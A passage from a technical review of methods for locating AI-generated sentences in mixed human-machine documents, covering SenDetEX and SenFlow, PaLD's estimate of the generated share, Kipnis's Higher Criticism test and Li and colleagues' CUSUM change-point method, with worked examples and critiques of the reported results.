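|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, with a threshold | 72.3% | – |
| Sequence of probabilities | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Probabilities and entropies | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Probabilities, entropies and embeddings | 97.4% | 95.0% |

Most of the improvement on news came from training a network on the sequence of probabilities instead of averaging them. So the probabilities contain much more evidence than the log-likelihood score uses, although some of that evidence may come from sentence length or another quirk of the dataset. Embeddings added less than three percentage points on news but more on stories, which the training data did not include.

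The absolute scores are doubtful because SenDetEX's F1 of 97.4% should correspond to a correlation between predicted and true labels above 0.9, but the paper reports 0.795. In MOSAIC, where the two measures are consistent, SenDetEX had a lower macro-F1 of 92.4%.

SenFlow's own ablations show smaller effects. Its average macro-F1 fell from 94.0% to 92.2% without the links between sentences, and to 93.2% without the network that processes the sequences of probabilities and entropies. Neither drop shows the full value of what was removed, because the embeddings still contained context from the whole document in the first test, and SenFlow still had summary statistics of the token probabilities in the second.

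The transfer tests on MOSAIC give a different picture of the embeddings. The columns show the average macro-F1 when the training data covered all the text types and generators, when the test used a new generator, and when it used a new type of text:

| Detector | All covered | New generator | New type of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqXGPT | 80.6% | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| SenDetEX | 92.4% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
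| SenFlow | 94.0% | 86.8% | 81.1% |

On a new type of text, SeqXGPT, which uses no embeddings, lost only about four points. SenDetEX lost more than 15 and ended up almost level with SeqXGPT. This agrees with the RoFT results, where probability features transferred better to new topics than features learned from the wording, but it conflicts with SenDetEX's own tests, in which embeddings helped on stories. The biomedical texts in MOSAIC are entirely in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation, so moving between them and news changes more than the topic.

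## PaLD: estimating how much of a text was generated

A single sentence gives a detector little text to work with, but a score for the whole document combines its human and generated parts. *PaLD* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2025) returns to scoring longer text, but converts the score into an estimate of the generated share instead of classifying the text as human or machine-written. Such classification is erratic on mixed text. When a model gradually overwrote two human texts, a RoBERTa detector still classified one as human when 75% of it was generated, but classified the other as machine-written at 25%. A second part of PaLD searches for the sentences that a model most likely wrote.

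### From a score to a share

PaLD first needs texts whose generated share is known. Lei and colleagues took human stories from WritingPrompts and restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, and masked between about 10% and 90% of the sentences at random. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence for each gap. In one breakfast review, "The pancakes were fluffy and bursting with blueberries" replaced a remark about a hamburger roll. They made 3,600 such texts from each source for calibration and 300 for testing, and measured the generated share by character count.

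They then ran a detector on every calibration text and grouped the scores by generated share, from 12.5% to 87.5%. For each group they drew a smooth curve showing how common each score was, and they blended neighbouring curves for the shares in between. These curves give the probability of a score for a known share. Bayes' rule reverses this to give the probability of each share $f$ for a known score $T$:

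$$P(f \mid T) \propto P(T \mid f)\,P(f)$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of each share before anyone scores the text. Lei and colleagues used a prior proportional to $f(1-f)$, which favours shares near 50%.

Suppose that only three shares of generated text are possible, with 100 calibration texts for each, and that a new text scores 0.5. The prior probabilities of the three shares are in the ratio 3:4:3.

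| Generated share | Calibration texts scoring near 0.5 | Prior weight | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 3 | 30 | 14% |
| 50% | 30 | 4 | 120 | 57% |
| 75% | 20 | 3 | 60 | 29% |

The best estimate is 50%, but 75% is quite possible. PaLD does the same calculation over the whole range of shares, then reports the most probable share and the shortest interval that contains the true share with a chosen probability.

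The curves record how the score changes with the share, so this method doesn't need the dilution formula's assumption that the two rise in proportion. But the score does have to change clearly as the share grows.

### How cleanly a score tracks the share

Lei and colleagues measure this with a normalised slope:

$$\sigma = \min_p \int_0^1 \frac{\partial Q_p(f)/\partial f}{W(f)}\,df$$

Here $Q_p(f)$ is the score that a fraction $p$ of texts with share $f$ fall below, and $W(f)$ is the width of the range that holds most scores at that share. If this width is the same at every share, $\sigma$ is how many widths the score moves as the share goes from 0 to 100%. A high $\sigma$ means that texts with different shares rarely get the same score.

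A RoBERTa classifier trained on fully human and fully generated texts produced the best of the five scores, with a value of 2.599. It was trained with LogitNorm, which discourages overconfident outputs and so lets the score change more gradually. Fast-DetectGPT had 1.784 and DetectGPT 1.496.

At a value of 2.6, one width of scores corresponds to about 38 percentage points of generated share, so even the best score leaves a wide range of plausible shares for a single text.

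### Accuracy of the share estimates

Lei and colleagues compared PaLD with detectors that label each sentence separately and add up the length of the flagged ones. They also trained RoBERTa to predict the share directly. The table gives the average absolute error in the share, so 0.1 means 10 percentage points:

| Method | WritingPrompts | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| PaLD, from the document's score | 0.116 | 0.137 |
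| PaLD, from the sentences it selects | 0.122 | 0.158 |
| RoBERTa trained to predict the share (better version) | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, sentence by sentence | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| Ghostbuster, sentence by sentence | 0.215 | 0.282 |
| The LogitNorm RoBERTa, sentence by sentence | 0.434 | 0.437 |

Ghostbuster is a feature-based detector, a logistic regression on selected features of token probabilities.

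Most of these baselines do no better than a constant answer. The paper's breakdown of the Yelp test set by share of generated text implies that answering 40% for every text would give an error of about 0.19, the same as Fast-DetectGPT. The LogitNorm RoBERTa's error of 0.437 equals the average share in that test set, which is the error from calling every sentence human. Its failure therefore probably reflects a bad threshold for short text, and doesn't show that sentences contain no evidence of generation. PaLD's error of 0.137 is lower than the constant answer's 0.19, but this lead is smaller than its lead over most of the baselines.

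PaLD's intervals are also wide. On WritingPrompts, intervals that contained the true share 77% of the time were about 0.33 wide on average. An interval might indicate that a model wrote between 30% and 63% of a story, and almost a quarter of such intervals would miss the true share. Still, intervals from the version of RoBERTa trained to predict them were 0.60 wide at similar coverage.

These results depend on the prior. With a prior that treats all shares as equally likely, the error on WritingPrompts rises from 0.116 to 0.155. The original prior suits the test texts, few of which have shares near 0 or 100%. It would suit essays from a school much less well if most students wrote theirs unaided.

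### Searching for the generated sentences

The second part of PaLD divides a document's sentences into two sets, joins the sentences within each set and scores the two resulting texts. If one set contains all the generated sentences and the other all the human ones, their scores should differ most. If both sets are mixed, their scores should be closer together. PaLD therefore picks the set $S$ that maximises

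$$T(S) - T(\text{all other sentences})$$

where a higher $T$ suggests machine writing. In a three-sentence text whose second sentence is generated, the scores might be:

| Set | Score of the set | Score of the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

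Sentence 2 alone gives the largest difference, so PaLD flags it. The search needs no threshold, and most of the texts it scores are longer than one sentence.

Each of $n$ sentences can be in the set or out of it, which gives $2^n$ sets. PaLD leaves out the empty set and the full set, so $2^n - 2$ remain. That is 6 sets for three sentences, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Ten sentences took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, so twenty would take over eight hours at the same speed. A faster version starts with the best single sentence and keeps adding whichever sentence increases the difference most. It took about 2 seconds for ten sentences but was less accurate:

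| Method (WritingPrompts) | Sentences labelled correctly | Texts with every sentence correct |
|---|---|---|
| PaLD, full search | 82.6% | 25.2% |
| PaLD, fast search | 74.1% | 7.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, sentence by sentence | 65.1% | 6.3% |

Labelling a whole text correctly is hard because one mislabelled sentence makes the result wrong. In 74% of the stories, the correct set of sentences ranked in the top 5% of possible sets, or about the top 51 of 1,022 for a ten-sentence text.

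### How much depends on the detector inside PaLD

PaLD can use any detector's score. Lei and colleagues tried five on WritingPrompts. The interval widths below are for coverage of 84–86%:

| Score | Normalised slope | Share error | Interval width | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with LogitNorm | 2.599 | 0.116 | 0.385 | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa | 2.160 | 0.163 | 0.526 | 79.8% |
| Ghostbuster | 1.889 | 0.151 | 0.553 | 61.9% |
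| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.784 | 0.235 | 0.671 | 65.3% |
| DetectGPT | 1.496 | 0.169 | 0.547 | 69.0% |

With Fast-DetectGPT as its score, PaLD's estimates of the generated share are worse than those from Fast-DetectGPT's own sentence labels (0.235 against 0.184), and its sentence accuracy is practically the same (65.3% against 65.1%). Its intervals are also almost uninformative, because they are about as wide as the 85% interval from PaLD's prior alone, which runs from 17% to 83%.

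Most of PaLD's advantage over Fast-DetectGPT thus depends on a trained score. However, that score is not enough without PaLD, since the same RoBERTa model labelled only 50.2% of sentences correctly when applied to them one at a time.

Accuracy is only loosely related to the normalised slope, although Lei and colleagues say the two go together. DetectGPT has the lowest slope but a smaller share error and a higher sentence accuracy than Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's error may be large because PaLD reports the most probable share. When many shares are almost equally probable, small bumps in the curves can move this estimate a long way. The median of the probability distribution would be a safer estimate because it minimises the expected absolute error.

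### Where PaLD does worse

PaLD is designed for text already known to be mixed, so another detector would first have to establish that a document contains generated text. PaLD's average estimate of the generated share was about 14% on fully human stories and 78% on fully generated ones. Its sentence search always flags at least one sentence, even in a fully human text. In the tests on human stories, it flagged only that minimum, one sentence in ten, but a teacher could still take that flag as evidence.

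Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar text. These results come from a PaLD calibrated on WritingPrompts with GPT-4o:

| Test text | Generating model | Share error | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | GPT-4o | 0.147 | 80.1% |
| Scientific abstracts | GPT-4o | 0.151 | 71.8% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-4o | 0.224 | 62.3% |
| WritingPrompts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.114 | 75.1% |
| Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.174 | 60.2% |
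| Short stories | GPT-2 XL | 0.227 | 55.5% |
| New York Times | GPT-2 XL | 0.236 | 47.7% |

PaLD estimated the generated share about as well when the generating model was Claude instead of GPT-4o. It did worse on Wikipedia, where an ordinary RoBERTa that judged the GPT-4o articles sentence by sentence was more accurate (73.5%). On the GPT-2 texts from the RoFT game, PaLD's sentence labels were close to chance. Lei and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa score transfers poorly to GPT-2, whose text is very different from that of newer models.

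The search also assumes that each sentence has one author. When Lei and colleagues made PaLD label sentences in pairs, so that some pairs had two authors, its accuracy on WritingPrompts fell from 82.6% to 70.6%. Real co-writing causes the same problem. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PaLD on CoAuthor, where writers often edited GPT-3's suggestions. Within a typical document, PaLD separated generated tokens from human ones with an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.765 for their own method, which averages scores over neighbouring tokens and ignores sentence boundaries.

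PaLD also does nothing to keep neighbouring sentences together, which may be why Li and colleagues found that it tends to report too many change points.

PaLD's calibration texts contain newly written sentences, but many people use models to edit existing ones. To build the benchmark OpAI-Bench, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models edit more and more sentences of human documents, with a different kind of edit at each step. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 16.3% of the original student essays and 19.7% after a model had polished 15% of the sentences. After further paraphrasing, restyling and compression, with half the sentences edited, it flagged only 7.9%. If the score falls as the share of edited text rises, curves calibrated on newly written sentences will give misleading estimates.

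### What this implies for log-likelihood and log-rank

Lei and colleagues did not test log-likelihood or log-rank in PaLD. Both would probably give poor estimates of the generated share, because they separate even fully human from fully generated texts less clearly than Fast-DetectGPT does. On stories by GPT-4o, the model that filled the gaps for PaLD, *DetectZoo* reports AUROCs of 0.85 for log-likelihood, 0.82 for log-rank and 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) found a similar gap in a paraphrasing test with Llama 3.2 3B, with 0.79 for both log-likelihood and log-rank and 0.93 for Fast-DetectGPT.

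If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.85 means that the average scores of fully human and fully generated stories are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. By the dilution formula, a chance variation of one standard deviation then has the same effect on the score as a change of 68 percentage points in the generated share. Under PaLD's prior, the share has a standard deviation of 22 points, which a log-likelihood score would reduce only to about 21.

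Plain scores do better when the shares vary more widely. *Beyond Binary* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict the generated share of news articles that were fully human, fully generated, polished or continued by Llama 3 8B. The average error was 0.198 with perplexity as the input and 0.184 with GLTR's rank counts. Perplexity's squared error was about half that of always predicting the same share, probably largely because half the articles were fully human or fully generated. But seven features that need no scoring model, such as grammatical errors and vocabulary richness, did about as well as perplexity (0.194). A fine-tuned RoBERTa had an average error of 0.022.

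A detector that flags a typical proportion of the words in every document can estimate the generated share fairly well without identifying the right words. In the *HACo-Det* tests by Su and colleagues, log-likelihood's word labels gave an error in the share of only 11 percentage points, although its AUROC on single words was 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

Plain log-likelihood would probably gain little from the sentence search either. Suppose all sentences are equally long and joining them doesn't change their token probabilities. A set's score is then the average of its sentences' scores, so the best set of any size consists of the highest-scoring sentences. The search would then amount to applying a threshold to single sentences, set separately for each document.

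That threshold would often be in the wrong place, because the largest difference between averages tends to come from one extreme sentence. If one person wrote ten sentences with normally distributed scores, the top sentence would score 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the rest, while the top five would average only 1.5 above the bottom five. The same reasoning applies to log-rank. Fast-DetectGPT also adds up contributions from individual tokens, which may explain why the search hardly improved its sentence accuracy.

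DetectGPT is a partial exception. Its sentence accuracy rose from 48.6%, no better than guessing, to 69.0% in PaLD. Comparing sentences within a document may have made up for a badly chosen threshold. Log-likelihood could gain in the same way if its threshold doesn't suit the documents.

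## Combining sentence tests to find a few foreign sentences

PaLD estimates how much of a text a model wrote, on the assumption that the text is mixed. *Separating the Human Touch from AI-Generated Text using Higher Criticism* (Kipnis, 2023) proposed a test for whether a text is mixed at all, which Kashtan and Kipnis revised in 2024. The test takes a document that a particular model may have written in full and checks it for a few foreign sentences, meaning sentences from any other source, such as a human editor. It still uses log-perplexity, but averaging over the document would dilute the effect of a few foreign sentences, so Kipnis tests every sentence and then checks whether too many of the results are unusual.

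### From log-perplexity to p-values

Each sentence's p-value is the fraction of the suspected model's sentences of the same length that have a log-perplexity at least as high. A p-value of 0.02 means that one in fifty of those sentences is at least as hard to predict. If the model wrote the sentence, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Human sentences tend to be less predictable, so they get small p-values more often.

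Because the test leaves out the shortest sentences, it cannot detect a brief remark that an editor slipped in.

### Higher Criticism

The statistician John Tukey told a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone. Tukey proposed testing whether there are more significant results than chance would explain, and called this Higher Criticism. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the test from the 5% level to a range of levels, because nobody knows in advance which level will show the excess.

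Kipnis sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, writes $p_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th smallest, and computes

$$\text{HC} = \max_{1 \le j \le \gamma n} \; \frac{j - n\,p_{(j)}}{\sqrt{j\,(1 - j/n)}}$$

If the suspected model wrote every sentence, about 10% of the p-values should be below 0.10, so $p_{(j)}$ should be close to $j/n$. The cap $\gamma$ (0.4 in the 2023 version) limits the search to the smaller p-values.

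Suppose that a document has 20 sentences. The five smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.010, and the rest are unremarkable, starting at 0.20:

| $j$ | $p_{(j)}$ | $j/n$ | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

HC is 2.48, reached at the fifth sentence. Kipnis simulated documents with no foreign sentences to find how high HC rises by chance. The revised paper's results imply that HC exceeds about 2.1 in 5% of such documents when they have 50 to 70 sentences. For 20 independent sentences, a direct calculation puts the 5% threshold below 2, so the example is significant.

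The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to allow for many tests, does not detect the foreign sentences in this example. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.003 × 20 = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. It does not use the other four small p-values.

When HC is significant, the method flags all the sentences up to the peak, here the five with p-values of 0.010 or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged sentences, would flag the same five. But if the five p-values were 0.02, 0.025, 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, it would flag none, while HC would still be 2.17. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) recommend HC for cases like this, where the evidence is strong enough to show that signals exist but too weak to identify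 them all.

HC can also miss a foreign sentence that Bonferroni catches. In Kipnis's formula, the first value can never be much above 1, however small the p-value. In a 60-sentence document, it takes four or five small p-values to reach 2.1, so one glaring foreign sentence isn't enough. Donoho and Jin's original formula, written in the same form, has $n\,p_{(j)}(1-p_{(j)})$ under the square root instead, which lets a single tiny p-value produce a huge score. But chance sometimes produces a tiny p-value too, so the critical value has to be much higher. In their simulations with 1,000 tests, it was 4.77 for a 5% false alarm rate and 30.27 for 0.1%.

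Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, found that the related Berk–Jones statistics detected sparse mixtures better than HC over a broad range of sample sizes. If an editor made very light changes to most sentences, Kipnis recommends Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values.

### Results on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

For a large-scale test, Kipnis inserted human sentences at random into machine-written research abstracts, news articles and Wikipedia introductions on the same topics, and joined several short texts to make longer ones. These are the percentages of mixed articles that the test detected at a nominal 5% false positive rate, with GPT-2 XL as the scoring model:

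| Human share | Sentences | Abstracts | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 24% | 25% | 34% |
| 10% | 100 | 34% | 35% | 49% |
| 10% | 200 | 48% | 47% | 66% |
| 20% | 50 | 49% | 37% | 54% |
| 20% | 100 | 66% | 52% | 74% |
| 20% | 200 | 81% | 70% | 89% |

When five sentences in a 50-sentence article are human-written, the test does better than chance but misses most such articles. The conditions were favourable, because the reference sentences came from the same collection of machine text as the articles and so matched them in topic, prompts and generating model.

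Tests on hand-edited articles were smaller. In 2023, Kipnis had ChatGPT write eight Wikipedia-style articles, and a human editor then added, rephrased or removed sentences. HC was significant for six of the eight edited articles and none of the originals. One of the two misses, an article on Marie Curie, had the highest share of edited sentences (20%), so the share alone doesn't determine whether HC detects the edits.

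The test was also poorly calibrated. If the reference sentences had matched the articles, the overall p-values of the eight originals should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but six were above 0.93. The originals evidently contained fewer surprising sentences than the reference text, which protected against false alarms but probably also made the test miss some edits.

The 2024 version has results for 18 hand-edited biographies. At the 5% level, the number of flags depended on the scoring model:

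| Scoring model | Edited biographies flagged | Unedited biographies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Phi-2, a newer small model from Microsoft, found twice as many edited biographies. But it also raised three false alarms in 18 texts, and a 5% false alarm rate should produce about one. Its threshold may have been looser in practice. The excess could also be chance, since a test with a true 5% rate would raise three or more false alarms in 18 texts about 6% of the time.

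The list of suspected sentences is less reliable than the result for the whole document. In a ChatGPT article on the Welsh Corgi, an editor had changed about 15 of the 95 sentences, and 81 sentences were long enough to test. HC was 2.91, but the suspects included sentences with p-values as high as 0.21, and about one in five ChatGPT sentences would have a p-value that low by chance. The published figures imply roughly 30 suspects, so at least half were ChatGPT's own sentences. Kipnis suggests examining the suspects by hand or by methods that don't rely on perplexity.

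### How rare and how faint the foreign sentences can be

The case for HC over other ways of combining p-values is mainly theoretical. Donoho and Jin consider $n$ test scores that follow a standard normal distribution, except for a small fraction $n^{-\beta}$ whose average is higher by $\sqrt{2r\log n}$ standard deviations. A larger $\beta$ means that the foreign scores are rarer, and a larger $r$ means that they stand out more. For large $n$, reliable detection is possible if $r$ exceeds

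$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\[4pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

and impossible by any method if $r$ is smaller. HC works everywhere above this limit without knowing $\beta$ or $r$. For Bonferroni, the second line of the formula applies at every $\beta$, so it needs stronger signals when the foreign scores are less rare.

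For a document of 100 sentences, the limits translate into these minimum shifts in log-perplexity, in standard deviations:

| Foreign sentences | Limit for HC | Limit for Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the worked example of dilution, a 25-token human sentence differed from a generated one by about one standard deviation. With that difference, HC would in theory need about six foreign sentences in 100 to detect them. Averaging would need about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 here, so HC's advantage is modest at this length.

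These figures are optimistic because the theory describes what happens as $n$ grows without bound. When 10 of 100 sentences are foreign, the theory requires no minimum shift for detection, yet Kipnis's test missed at least half of such articles.

These limits apply to detecting whether a text contains any foreign sentences. Identifying which sentences are foreign requires a stronger signal, and Donoho and Jin describe a smaller region where that is possible. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) likewise derives separate limits for detecting, discovering and classifying generated tokens that carry a watermark, a statistical pattern that a generator inserts on purpose.

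### Why the generating model need not be the best scorer

It seems natural to score a document with the model suspected of writing it. Kipnis argues that another model may be better. Let $G_0$ be the generating model, $G_1$ the source of the foreign sentences and $P$ the scoring model. By the identity for expected log-perplexity, the average gap between foreign and generated sentences is

$$H(G_1) - H(G_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(G_1 \,\|\, P) - D_{\text{KL}}(G_0 \,\|\, P)$$

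The two entropies don't depend on the scoring model, so the best scoring model maximises the difference between the third and fourth terms. It should therefore predict the foreign sentences badly and the generated ones well. Choosing $P = G_0$ makes the fourth term zero, but a different model might raise the third term by more than it raises the fourth.

Kipnis also argues informally that $G_0$ is a worse choice than any model that imitates humans less well than $G_0$ does. The argument relies on an inequality from information geometry that holds only for certain families of distributions, and a handful of available language models may not form such a family.

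The argument also assumes that the scoring model doesn't affect how much the scores vary. Suppose, for example, that a language has only two words, and that the generating model uses the first 80% of the time while a human uses it 50% of the time. If the scoring model also assigns the first word a probability of 80%, the gap in log-perplexity is 0.42 and the standard deviation per generated word is 0.55. If it assigns 95%, the gap rises to 0.88, but the standard deviation rises to 1.18. The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is 0.75 in both cases, so the larger gap doesn't make detection easier.

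Kipnis's conclusion differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who argued in *DivScore* that the scoring model should be close to the generating model. Experiments give Kipnis some support. On all three datasets, GPT-2 XL separated individual ChatGPT sentences from human ones better than the newer Falcon 7B and Llama 13B did. But none of the three models wrote the text, so the comparison doesn't test whether the generating model itself would have done worse.

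### When the assumptions fail

The tester must know which model to suspect and have many sentences from that model on similar subjects. A significant HC means only that some sentences don't look like the reference text. A human editor could have caused the difference, but so could a second language model, a different prompt or a higher sampling temperature.

Sentences in a document also share a topic. Suppose that an unusual subject raises the log-perplexity of every sentence in a 60-sentence article by half a standard deviation. About 37% of the p-values, instead of 20%, would then be below 0.2, and HC would be about 2.7. The test would report foreign sentences even though one model wrote the whole article.

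Kipnis notes that HC tolerates dependence between nearby sentences fairly well but can lose power when the dependence extends across a document. The recommended remedy is to set the critical value from complete documents written by the suspected model instead of from simulated independent p-values. This would reduce false alarms caused by topic, as long as the reference documents cover a similar range of subjects.

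Some of the model's own sentences will also look human. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) treats such passages as draws from the human distribution and shows that they increase the number of sentences a detector needs. In Kipnis's test, the reference text already contains such sentences, so they shouldn't cause false alarms if they are spread evenly across documents, but they do make foreign sentences harder to spot.

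### Looking for machine sentences in human text

A teacher is more likely to suspect that a student's essay contains a few generated sentences. The same procedure can test for this if the reference sentences are human-written and the p-values measure how unusually *low* a sentence's log-perplexity is. The tester then no longer needs to know which model the student used.

But human writing is a less uniform baseline than machine writing. Hao and Fauss found that human essays covered a much broader range of perplexity than ChatGPT's. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human texts had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 40.0 (standard deviation 19.3), and machine texts averaged 30.2 (standard deviation 12.2). A few human sentences can therefore be extreme compared with machine text, while machine sentences tend to fall within the human range.

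*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives the detection limit for cases where the foreign scores are more or less spread out than the rest. If sentences varied like these texts and their log-perplexities were normally distributed, the limit would be about 7 human sentences in a machine text of 100 sentences, and about 9 machine sentences in a human text of the same length. The difference in spread alone therefore makes machine sentences in a human text only slightly harder to detect than human sentences in a machine text.

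Differences between writers are a bigger problem, because HC would respond to a consistently simple vocabulary just as it does to an unusual topic. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), which also computes p-values against human writing, uses a separate reference for each category of text because scores differ so much between categories. These references don't correct for differences between students writing the same kind of essay.

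Watermarks avoid this difficulty. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) tests whether a text is entirely human, using a detector that includes HC as a special case. The distribution of the detector's scores on human text is known from the watermark's design, so the false positive rate doesn't depend on how predictable the writer is. The detector works only if the generating model inserted a watermark.

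Nobody appears to have published a test of Kipnis's method on models newer than GPT-3.5. Results for log-likelihood on whole documents suggest that the method would do worse on some newer models. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), log-likelihood had an average AUROC of only 0.53 on Korean essays, abstracts and editorials from five generating models. If single sentences carry as little signal, foreign sentences will rarely get the small p-values that HC relies on.

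## Finding the boundaries by change-point detection

Higher Criticism ignores sentence order when it pools the p-values, so shuffling a document's sentences would not change the result. But order is informative, because someone who asks a model for help often gets several sentences in a row, so if one sentence is generated, the next one probably is too. The method that Li and colleagues published in May 2026 uses this pattern by treating the sentence scores as a time series and applying change-point detection, which looks for positions where their average shifts.

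### The CUSUM statistic

The method first gives every sentence a score from an existing detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT, where higher scores suggest machine writing. Suppose that eight sentences score 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.0, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9. The CUSUM statistic (short for "cumulative sum") measures how well a cut after sentence $t$ divides $n$ scores into a low group and a high group:

$$C(t) = \sqrt{\frac{t\,(n-t)}{n}}\;\left|\bar{Y}_{1:t} - \bar{Y}_{t+1:n}\right|$$

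Here $\bar{Y}_{1:t}$ is the average score up to the cut and $\bar{Y}_{t+1:n}$ is the average after it.

| Cut after sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| CUSUM | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

CUSUM peaks at 1.34 after the fourth sentence, so that is the best place to cut.

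An average over few sentences varies more by chance, and the square root corrects for this. Without it, one extreme sentence at the start or end would often produce the largest difference, as a single sentence can in PaLD's search.

A peak counts as a change point only if it exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues use the square root of the logarithm of the number of sentences, which is 1.44 for eight sentences. This threshold suits scores that have been divided by the standard deviation of their noise, which is about 0.2 within each half of the example. The peak is 1.34 before this division, which is below the threshold, and almost 7 after it.

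A document can have several change points, and shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in the CUSUM. If three human sentences scoring 0 are followed by two generated ones scoring 1 and then three more human ones scoring 0, the highest CUSUM over all eight sentences is 0.55. Over the first five, which contain only one shift, it is 1.10. The method therefore computes CUSUM on 200 randomly chosen stretches of the document and keeps those with a peak above the threshold. It cuts the document at the peak of the shortest stretch kept, then repeats the process on the text before and after the cut.

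### Weighting the sentences and labelling the segments

The plain formula gives a four-word sentence the same weight as a forty-word sentence, although the short one's score is much noisier. Suppose a human-written passage has a 40-token sentence scoring 0.1 and a 5-token sentence scoring 1.0. Their plain average is 0.55, which could look like a shift towards machine writing, while their length-weighted average is 0.2.

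Li and colleagues' main version uses weighted averages and replaces the numbers of sentences under the square root with total weights. In theory, the best weight for a sentence is one divided by the variance of its score. If tokens are independent and the score is an average over them, this amounts to weighting by the number of tokens. But in tests on stories, weighting by the square of the number of tokens worked better. The scores of short sentences may be noisier than their length implies, because the opening words of a sentence scored on its own are hard to predict.

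After finding the boundaries, the method must still determine whether a human or a machine wrote each segment. It scores each segment again as a continuous text, sorts the scores into two clusters, and labels the higher cluster machine-written. The clustering needs no fixed threshold, but the method needs one to classify a whole document when it has no change points.

The clustering always puts at least one segment in each of its two clusters, so if the method finds a false change point in a fully human essay, it will label part of the essay machine-written.

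### How short an insertion can be

Li and colleagues prove that the weighted method finds the right number of boundaries, with high probability, if the evidence in every segment exceeds a constant times $\log(N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of sentences and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. The evidence in a segment is the squared gap between the average human and machine scores, multiplied by the segment's information. The information is the sum of one over the variance for each sentence in the segment, so it grows with the segment's length.

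In the earlier dilution example, the gap is 0.6 and the standard deviation per token is 3, so each token contributes 0.36/9 = 0.04 to the evidence. In a 20-sentence document, $\log N$ is 3.0. Ignoring $\delta$ and assuming the unknown constant is 1, a segment would need about 75 tokens, or three average sentences. The constant could be quite different, but halving the gap would still quadruple the required length, here to 300 tokens. A short insertion can therefore go undetected, especially if the detector separates the two authors poorly.

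The same trade-off limits how precisely the method can locate a boundary it detects. Li and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method using the same scores can do better by more than a constant factor. A better detector, however, would widen the gap between human and machine scores and make shorter insertions detectable.

For the unweighted version, the guarantee depends on the noisiest sentence in the document, so one very short sentence can weaken it. The main proofs assume independent scores, though Li and colleagues later allow some dependence between neighbouring sentences. But they still assume that all human sentences have the same expected score. This assumption fails at plot twists, where Kushnareva and colleagues saw peaks in perplexity, and at the first sentence of a paragraph, which is less predictable.

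### WindowDiff and the value of finding nothing

Li and colleagues score predicted boundaries with WindowDiff, which slides a window along the text and compares the numbers of true and predicted boundaries inside it. In the usual version, the score is the fraction of windows in which the two numbers differ, so 0 is perfect. Comparing sentence labels one by one would not show whether a method breaks a passage into too many pieces.

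In the eight-sentence example, a window covering three possible boundaries can take five positions. Placing the boundary one sentence too late gives a WindowDiff of 0.4, and missing it gives 0.6, so the near miss still receives two-thirds of the penalty for the complete miss.

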